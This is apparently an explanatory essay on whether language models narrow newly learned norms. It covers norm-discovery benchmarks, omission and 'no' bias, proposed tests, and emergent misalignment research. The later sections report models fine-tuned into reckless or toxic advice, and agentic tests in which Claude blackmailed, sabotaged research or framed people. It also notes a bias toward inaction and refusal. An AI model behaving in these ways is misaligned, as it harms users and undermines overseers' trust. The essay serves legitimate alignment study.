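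Their score penalizes such answers. It is the average number of times each of the model's hypotheses helps explain an observation, divided by the same average for the simplest answer. If the simplest answer is "All cats are cute", which explains three observations, then three hypotheses that each repeat one observation would score one third.

The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3 70B on these puzzles, but they also had more trouble finding the simplest explanation than finding a valid one. Worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat when they were as complex as the puzzle, but very simple ones made little difference.

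Training can strengthen the preference for the simplest explanation a little. Sun and Saparov trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles of this kind and tested it on new ones. The share of answers that matched the simplest explanation rose by 11 percentage points on the easiest puzzles but by only 1.5 points on the hardest.

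## Do language models narrow a new norm?

A model that narrows its answers about numbers may not do the same for norms. To test this directly, researchers would tell a model about violations of an invented rule and ask what else breaks the rule. They would vary the number of violations, the size of the violators' group, or whether people caused an outcome or only allowed it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

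Most evaluations of models' moral abilities have mainly checked whether models match human judgments, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) examined when people may break a rule, so the models had to apply a rule instead of inferring one from violations. The nearest evidence on whether models narrow a new norm comes from two experiments in which models had to discover a hidden norm, and from studies of whether models prefer inaction in moral dilemmas.

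### Discovering a hidden norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model as a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café laid out on a grid. The model had errands to complete, while five to nine scripted agents ran their own. The community enforced one of 50 arbitrary norms. Some put part of the room off limits, some allowed movement only on certain turns, and others required a zigzag queue or reserved a door for one social group. Agents could break the norm, but a red X appeared on any that did.

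The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm and write down its belief. It then ran new errands using that belief, without updating it. An episode counted as a success if the newcomer finished its errands and never broke the norm.

| | Successful episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| Four smaller open models | 0 to 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 |
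| People, best attempt at each norm | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms when it was given them, so its main difficulty was inferring them. The human score overstates how well a typical person did, because about four people tried each norm and only the best attempt counted.

The size principle matters less in this task than in the number game. Agents choose their moves to complete their errands, and the community then either marks each move as a violation with a red X or lets it pass. The learner therefore sees labelled cases, including many permitted moves. It can eliminate an overly broad rule as soon as an agent breaks it without getting a red X.

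The models often failed to do even this. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule but received no red X. It revised the belief only when the community penalized one of the model's own moves. Li and colleagues present this as a typical failure. Across the experiment, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply.

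This pattern suggests that models may struggle to narrow a norm, because narrowing depends on noticing what never appears among the violations. But tracking agents on a grid for 200 steps is much harder than reading a short list of complaints, so the models might do better with a list. The results also don't show whether the models' wrong beliefs were usually too broad or too narrow. Some norms applied only to certain social groups, but the researchers scored them together with other norms about sharing space and resources.

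Training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions under some of the norms. Its success rate on new norms of the same general type rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested norms about how to write. A newcomer debated difficult exam questions with two other agents, who shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise, they replied "No response."

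A newcomer agent that could only look back at recent debates mostly failed to follow the 48 norms, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. It did considerably better when a separate module rewrote its messages to fit the norm, but success varied with the type of norm and the model the module used.

The researchers then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm required a particular symbol, and some agents also used a triangle or the words "side" and "velmish". The module described the norm as requiring all four in every response. In general, the better a module followed the real norm, the more of these habits it copied.

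The size principle could explain some of this copying. These examples show what the community accepts, whereas a complaint shows what it forbids. If the norm required only the symbol, it would be a suspicious coincidence for every accepted message to contain the triangle too. Narrowing the set of accepted messages makes the norm more demanding, so the principle leads a learner to forbid more after seeing compliance, even though it leads the learner to forbid less after seeing violations. But each habit belonged to an individual agent, so the newcomer should also have seen the community accept messages without it, which would rule out a norm requiring the habit.

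Children copy unnecessary actions too, but less when copying has a downside. To test whether models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that use many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the models. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half.

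Li and colleagues ran a similar check with a better result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. This test was easier because the model had already mastered the norms, and the red X also identified violations more clearly than a refusal to reply.

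### Do models prefer inaction?

Research on omission bias is closer to the question of doing and allowing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and the other nine pitted self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did.

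The four models showed a similar preference in dilemmas about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

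Cheung and colleagues confirmed the omission bias with 474 more people, and again with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They also found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no". A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and also when asked whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping, so rewording the question reverses its advice. In the Reddit dilemmas, this rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

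The biases seem to come from training models to be chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the base version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the driver does nothing in either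 version even though the deer dies in only one.

The share of pairs with two "no" answers averaged 30 percent across eight models, ranging from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Among five further models, it ranged from 6 percent for GPT-4o to 25 percent for GLM-4.6, and was 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. In a random sample from the full pool, the eight-model average was lower, at 17 percent.

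However, "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. A model that answered "no" to every question would therefore score 100 percent for omission bias. Since Cheung and colleagues had already found a separate bias towards "no", the size of the omission bias in this test is uncertain.

Models also differ a lot in their preferences about action. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o and o1-mini for advice on the trolley problem 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5 percent of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2 percent. GPT-4o advised pushing a man off a footbridge in 0 percent of its answers and o1-mini in 40.1 percent.

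### Preferring inaction is different from reading a rule as act-based

These results don't show how a model would interpret a new rule. Each choice in a dilemma has a drawback, and the model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each one. In the shared house, a model might advise the lodger to leave the window open because closing it would wake a sleeping housemate, even if it interprets the rule as a ban on letting the cat get out.

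A model can also rate an omission as less bad than an act and still classify both as breaking the rule. Omission bias concerns how bad something is or what somebody should do, which is a separate question from whether the rule covers only acts, as it does on an act-based reading.

The two also respond differently to evidence. Suppose a housemate complains that somebody saw the cat heading for an open window and did nothing. The complaint shows that the rule also covers failing to act, so a learner that had read the rule as act-based should change its answer. A general preference for inaction gives a model no reason to do so.

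The biases can still make a model look as if it had narrowed the norm. When asked whether the lodger broke the rule by leaving the window open, a model biased towards "no" gives the same answer as one that reads the rule as act-based. Chatbot training might also give a model a prior in favor of act-based rules. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the violations and see how the answers change.

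### A test of whom a new rule covers

The island experiment with people could be adapted to test language models. A prompt could describe an island where 50 Morvs and 50 Tullans wear ribbons. An official has a complete list of the people whose ribbons break a local rule, draws some names from it at random and announces them. Everyone named is a Morv. The model then estimates how likely a Tullan's ribbon is to break the rule too.

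A parochial rule, covering only Morvs, is half the size of an inclusive one, so each violation favors it by 2 to 1. With equal priors, the probability that the rule is inclusive after n violations is:

p(inclusive | n violations) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

The table compares this prediction with the answers other learners would give. The learner with t = 0.2 discounts the sample about as much as a typical cautious person in Navarro and colleagues' experiments.

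| Learner | 1 violation | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sampling, equal priors | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Strong sampling, prior of 10 to 1 for inclusive rules | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Mixed sampling (t = 0.2), equal priors | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Weak sampling, equal priors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always says yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

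The change from one column to the next is more informative than any single answer, because under strong sampling each new violation halves the odds of the inclusive rule, regardless of the prior.

A second version of the prompt would name the same Morvs, but a visitor would choose to ask only about Morvs, and the official would confirm that each one is breaking the rule. This is weak sampling, so the answer should stay at 0.50 however many Morvs the visitor asks about. A model that narrows equally in both versions may just be associating the rule with the group mentioned repeatedly in the prompt.

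The test should also vary the number of Morvs. After two violations, a strong-sampling learner would give the inclusive rule a probability of 0.04 if Morvs made up 20 of the 100 ribbon-wearers, 0.20 if they made up 50, and 0.39 if they made up 80. Counting how often the word "Morv" appears among the violators wouldn't produce this difference.

### The same test for doing and allowing

A prompt can test whether a model reads a rule as act-based only if it specifies how many ways there are to cause an outcome and how many ways there are to allow it. Everyday cases such as the cat don't specify these numbers, but a case about an invented machine can. Suppose a hall lamp has five switches that turn it off and five timers that turn it off unless somebody resets them. A person can turn the lamp off by pressing a switch, or allow it to turn off by not resetting a timer.

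An official draws violations at random from a complete record, and every violation drawn involves pressing a switch. The model is then asked whether someone would break the rule by letting a timer run out when they saw it and could easily have reset it. An act-based rule covers 5 ways for the lamp to go out and an outcome-based rule covers all 10, so the predictions are the same as for the island.

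With 45 timers instead of five, each violation would favor the act-based rule by 10 to 1, and the probability of the broader rule would fall to 0.09 after one violation. If a model simply preferred inaction, there would be no reason to expect the number of timers to matter.

The last step would be to add a violation in which somebody ignored a timer. No act-based rule can produce this violation, so the probability that ignoring a timer breaks the rule should rise to 1. A model that still answers "no" is biased toward inaction or the word "no", or it has failed to use the example.

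### Separating narrowing from other effects

Models can be biased toward either "yes" or "no" when they answer yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify. Changing English questions with two named options into yes-or-no questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. In the proposed test, a strong bias toward "no" would make a model appear to have narrowed the norm after a single violation, while a strong bias toward "yes" would make it appear to prefer inclusive and outcome-based rules.

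Newer models have subtler biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models to separate a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for the option printed first or last. He also measured whether a model preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91, which came from a preference of 0.70 for "no" and 0.21 for the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias of this kind but had a preference of 0.42 for affirming.

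Asking the question both ways can cancel much of this bias. Suppose a model gives the inclusive rule a probability of 20 percent, but a bias towards "yes" adds 15 percentage points to that answer. The model will answer "yes" 35 percent of the time when asked whether a Tullan is breaking the rule, and 95 percent of the time when asked whether a Tullan is keeping to it. The second figure implies a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule, and the average of 35 and 5 is the original 20 percent. This correction fails when answers reach 0 or 100 percent, so asking for probabilities as well would help.

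The model could also answer in its own words, and a second model could classify the answer. When Huang did this for moral dilemmas, two families of judge models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored. The test should also include easy questions about another ribbon-wearing Morv, who breaks the rule under either reading, and a Morv without a ribbon, who has done nothing the examples connect with the rule.

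If the rule were about a familiar moral matter, such as hitting people, a model could answer from what it learned about hitting in training. *NormGym* and *Reading the Room* avoid this problem by using arbitrary norms. Researchers should also avoid reusing the Hibbles and Glerks, since those experiments may be in a model's training data. Once they have results for ribbons, they could repeat the test with a harmful act. A stronger prior for inclusive rules should change the starting odds, but each violation should still halve them.

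Additional examples can also narrow a rule by eliminating alternatives, rather than through the size principle. If the first violator is a tall Morv with a red ribbon, the rule might be about height or ribbon color, and a second violator who is short and wears a blue ribbon would eliminate both possibilities. The prompts should therefore describe people only by their group and whether they wear a ribbon, so that more violations don't rule anything out.

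Listing the candidate rules in the prompt could have a large effect, since GPT-4o's answers in the number game became much more like people's when the prompt listed the properties of the numbers. Half the prompts could say that the rule covers either Morvs alone or everyone, and the other half could leave this out. If a model narrowed the norm only when given the list, it could probably compare the rules but had trouble thinking of them. Because the list would stay the same as violations accumulated, it couldn't by itself produce a gradual change.

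The phrase "drawn at random from a complete list" may also lead a reasoning model to recognize a probability exercise and calculate the answer. That would show that it can apply the size principle, but someone explaining house rules won't describe how they sampled their examples. In a more natural version, a resident could mention the last few people who got into trouble over their ribbons. Comparing the two versions would show whether the model narrows the norm without an explicit cue.

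### What the results would mean

The clearest evidence for the size principle would be answers that fall as violations accumulate, fall faster when the group is smaller, and stay level when the visitor chooses whom to ask about. A gradual fall might still resemble human learning, but researchers would need to test people to find out, because nobody has given them the same task with one, two, four and eight violations.

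If the answers stayed near 0.50 in every version, the model might be treating the violations as weak evidence, or it might answer 0.50 whenever it is unsure. The easy questions would help show which. If the answers rose, the model might be inferring from repeated complaints that the island enforces its rule strictly against everyone. It would then warn Tullans more than the evidence supports, while a model that narrowed too quickly would tell them they were safe when they might not be.

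Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model performs the Bayesian calculation internally. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) makes this point about models that recommend actions. Different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model can choose as a Bayesian would without holding the corresponding beliefs. Asking for probabilities after each number of violations would rule out some of these alternatives, because the model would have to match a whole curve rather than a single choice.

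The results might also bear on Nichols's theory that people learn the scope of moral rules through general statistical reasoning. May suggests that it might count against the theory if AI systems don't learn moral rules under the conditions children face. He also sees a practical use for the theory, since it identifies mechanisms that engineers could try to build into AI.

A failure on the island or lamp task would be weak evidence against Nichols, because a model that also doesn't narrow for numbers or made-up words may lack the general ability that his theory relies on. A bigger problem for his theory would be a model that narrows reliably for numbers and made-up words but can't do so for norms, even when it understands the candidate rules and the prompt makes the sampling clear. A nativist could then argue that learning norms requires something more specific, although chatbot training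 might also explain the difference.

Success would also be limited evidence for Nichols. Current models are trained on far more language than any child hears, and much of it discusses moral rules and the difference between doing and allowing. If humans have an innate preference for act-based rules, a model could learn that preference from human writing. Success would show that a system without a built-in moral grammar can narrow a norm, but not that a child's experience is enough to learn to do so.

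Following May's suggestion would require a model with more childlike training. The small models that Wang, Shi and Misra trained on 26 million words of conversation with children are a possible starting point. Researchers could train one model on conversations in which adults object almost entirely to things that children do, and another on conversations in which adults also often object to failures to act. They would then give both models the same examples of violations of a new rule. Nichols's theory predicts that the second model will more often generalize the rule to forbid allowing the outcome. If the two models gave the same answers, that would count against the theory only if earlier tests had shown that both could narrow the meaning of a new word, since models this small might be unable to narrow either words or rules.

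## Why can narrow examples teach broad conduct?

The island and lamp tests would measure what a model concludes about somebody else's rule. Examples can also change how a model itself behaves, and the result can look like the opposite of narrowing. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) language models on conversations in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also responded in toxic ways to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

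Every example was about code, and "write insecure code" covers far fewer cases than "behave badly", so a learner that follows the size principle should have given more probability to the narrow rule with each example.

Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user wanted for an educational reason. Neither set misbehaved elsewhere. The educational condition is more informative because it shows that learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause the effect. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, but wouldn't secretly give it to someone who wanted a safe program.

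### Do the training examples favor a narrow rule?

In fine-tuning of this kind, researchers supply the requests and the model usually learns to predict only the assistant's responses, so this is weak sampling, as with the labelled numbers. An assistant that harms every user and one that harms only users who ask for code would both respond to a request for code with insecure code. The data therefore don't favor either one, however many requests for code they contain.

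As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a learner considers three characters that an assistant might have: helpful (prior probability 0.99), reckless about everything (0.008) and reckless only about money (0.002). The learner then sees reckless answers to financial questions. Both reckless characters always answer such questions recklessly, and the helpful one does so by mistake one time in ten.

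The table compares two learners. One ignores the fact that every question is about money. The other treats it as weak evidence, so each example's topic favors the money-only character by 1.1 to 1.

| Examples | Reckless about money | Reckless about everything, topic ignored | Reckless about everything, topic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
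| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

For both learners, the first few examples make general recklessness much more probable, because they count against the helpful character. The learner that ignores the topic then keeps the probability of general recklessness at 0.80, since its prior favored general over money-only recklessness by 4 to 1 and no example changes that ratio. The other learner shifts toward money-only recklessness as it sees more examples.

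The same reasoning explains the educational condition, in which the user has a good reason to want insecure code. A helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples don't count against the helpful character, and the prior still favors it.

A Bayesian account can therefore accommodate emergent misalignment only if the prior favors broad characters. Such a prior is plausible, because "reckless" is a simpler description than "reckless about money but careful otherwise", and human writing probably contains few people who sabotage a customer's code but are kind in every other way. But the prior is not enough, because each example must also provide almost no evidence about scope. If each one favored the narrow character by even 1.1 to 1, 73 examples would outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the broad one, and fine-tuning datasets often contain thousands of examples.

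Nobody has measured this prior, which is a weakness of the account. The prior could have been 4 to 1 or 1 to 4, so the account would have fitted a high or a low rate of misbehavior equally well.

### Does the effect shrink with more examples?

Afonin and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect by putting narrow harmful examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what the effect depends on. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about either finance or extreme sports and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects.

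When the prompt presented the answers as examples of how the assistant responds, 30.6 percent of the model's own answers were misaligned after the finance examples and 32.3 percent after the sports examples. The rates were almost as high on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.

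The same reckless answers had almost no effect when the prompt presented them as documents to consult, and fewer than 1 percent of responses were misaligned. In a separate test with one set of finance examples, the rate was zero when the prompt labelled them as negative examples. Asking the model to continue the pattern in the documents raised the rate from 0 to 68 percent, but the same request with safe documents produced no misaligned answers.

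This fits the idea that the model infers a character, because a document containing bad advice isn't evidence of how the assistant behaves. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following predicts much the same pattern. A model that does what the prompt suggests will act badly when told to continue bad behavior.

They also varied the number of examples. The table shows the percentage of Gemini's answers that were misaligned after examples of reckless financial advice or of common false beliefs.

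| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

The financial figures look like narrowing because they start high and fall as consistent examples accumulate, much like the figures for the learner that counts the topic. The figures for false beliefs rise and then don't fall steadily, but false beliefs span many subjects, so those examples gave the model no single topic to narrow to.

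Gemini refused more often as the prompts grew longer, which could also explain the fall. A model that has narrowed should still give reckless financial advice after 64 examples, whereas one that has begun to treat the prompt as suspect should stop. The experiment didn't track answers to financial questions separately, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Liu and colleagues also used only one set of examples for each kind, and they warn that the particular examples or the length of the prompt could have caused the fall.

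The effect also didn't appear in every model tested. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9 percent of the time after the finance examples, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in a smaller test.

### Misbehavior fades with distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on some subjects than on others. If fine-tuning had given the models a generally bad character, they should have misbehaved about equally on every subject. The researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another model scored how harmful each answer was.

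Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average of the training data. Prompts farther from that average tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer of each model that gave the best result, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker.

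The format of the examples also mattered. In one dataset, an assistant says it has odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues rewrote these statements as programming functions that return the same sentences. Across their datasets, presenting the same content as code instead of advice or conversation cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. The test questions were also conversational, so they resembled the advice more than the code.

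These results resemble the number game, where people who had seen 16, 23, 19 and 20 judged numbers less and less likely to fit the rule the further they lay outside that range. A Bayesian learner can produce this gradual decline by averaging over many rules of intermediate scope, such as "reckless about money", "reckless when giving advice" and "reckless in conversation". But researchers must then specify which intermediate rules to include. If they take these rules from the model's own representations, most of the prediction comes from those representations and little from Bayes' rule.

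The findings also suggest that such training does not always bring out the same bad character. Earlier work had found that training on different harmful datasets changed models in nearly the same internal direction. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was only −0.04. After training on medical advice, 4.48 percent of the model's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Removing the medical direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent.

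### When the broad solution is easier to train

The training process may also help explain the spread. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task alone.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the training responses a little more probable. If those responses give reckless financial advice, the model can fit them by becoming more reckless on every subject, or by detecting questions about money and becoming reckless only on those. If the general change requires less adjustment, the model will tend to learn it first. Once the model predicts the training responses well, further training does little to restrict the recklessness to money, because the data contain no questions on other subjects for which reckless answers would be penalized. A model that did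 learn the restriction could also lose it in later training for the same reason.

A Bayesian account can describe this by giving a high prior to whatever is easy to learn. But that prior would depend on the training method and perhaps on when training stopped, so it would no longer represent the probabilities the model assigned before it saw the examples. The order of independent examples also makes no difference in exact Bayesian learning, but it may affect what a network trained in small steps learns. If order affects how far misbehavior spreads, no choice of prior could explain that effect.

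Adding good answers on other subjects to the training data should help under either description. A generally reckless assistant wouldn't give those answers, so they would be direct evidence against the broad character, much as learning that 12 doesn't fit a rule would rule out "even numbers".

### When good conduct stays narrow

By contrast, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

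*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model working at a fictional company could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 percent of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation in very similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15 percent.

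They next produced transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values. To get these, they added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed them before training. The rate fell to about 3 percent with the best version, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

A very different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth of the largest set. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant itself was never tempted and had no tools to misuse. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit, while training on close copies of the test didn't reduce misbehavior on that audit.

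The size principle can explain part of this. Ten thousand transcripts about tempted office assistants fit "don't give in when tempted at work" as well as they fit "be honest", so a learner that prefers the narrower rule might not apply the lesson elsewhere. But the principle can't easily explain why the rate stayed at 15 percent in situations so close to the training data. An assistant that misbehaves 22 percent of the time resists 78 percent of the time, so each transcript would favor "always resists" over "behaves as before" by 1/0.78, or about 1.3 to 1, and 28 transcripts together would favor it by about 1,000 to 1.

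A more likely explanation is that learning to predict most of the transcripts required little change to the model's weights. Claude had written them, and the researchers kept those in which it behaved well, so most were close to what the model would have written anyway. A well-trained model rarely writes insecure code for an unsuspecting user, so learning to predict such code takes a larger change.

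### What decides whether the lesson spreads?

Bad conduct appears to spread more readily than good conduct partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They call a model broadly misaligned if it misbehaves in 4 or 5 percent of its answers to unrelated questions, but they say a model has learned too narrowly if it still misbehaves 15 percent of the time after safety training. Both models may have generalized partially, but developers hoped for no generalization in the first case and full generalization in the second.

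Reasons do seem to matter, though. A good reason for requesting insecure code stopped the misbehavior from spreading. Reasons for resisting temptation made good behavior more reliable, and advice full of such reasons carried over to situations where the model had to act. The reason changes which characters could have produced the response. Many kinds of assistant might not blackmail an engineer, including one that never noticed the opportunity, but far fewer would explain that using private information to coerce somebody is wrong. Ruling out characters in this way is ordinary Bayesian elimination and doesn't depend on the size of any rule.

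The quality of the reasons mattered too. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely less often than before training.

Developers can also change what a model expects before it sees any examples of conduct. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on expectations about AIs from its original training text, which includes science fiction about villainous AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none written to match the tests, and the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.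 In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic similarly found that alignment training generalized better when a model had first learned the content of its specification.

This resembles the overhypotheses of Ayars and Nichols, whose participants used earlier rules to interpret a new one. Kutasov and colleagues hoped that if a model first learned about Claude's character in detail from documents, training it on a few of Claude's traits would bring out the rest. Their results are consistent with that, but the documents might also have improved behavior directly, without changing how the model learned from later examples. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training models with and without the documents on the same narrow examples and comparing how much each model's behavior changed.

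It is less clear how much of this applies to examples in a prompt. A model's original training taught it to predict questions as well as answers, so it has more reason to treat a run of financial questions in a prompt as evidence about how broadly the norm applies. Fine-tuning on responses alone removes that reason because it doesn't train the model to predict the questions. Prompting and fine-tuning can also affect similar models differently. Qwen3.5 showed no effect from harmful examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning on insecure code made a model from the same family misbehave.

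Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting in four models. After fine-tuning on insecure code, harmful answers again became less common with distance from the training data (average correlation −0.75). With eight harmful examples in the prompt instead, harmful answers became more common with distance (average correlation +0.43). The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on a general evil persona. But the prompt examples were harmful answers to general questions, and they still measured distance from the insecure code, which wasn't in the prompt. A fairer comparison would use the same narrow examples for both methods, vary their number, and test the models both on the examples' topic and on others. If more examples make a model generalize more narrowly, its misbehavior should persist on that topic and fade elsewhere.
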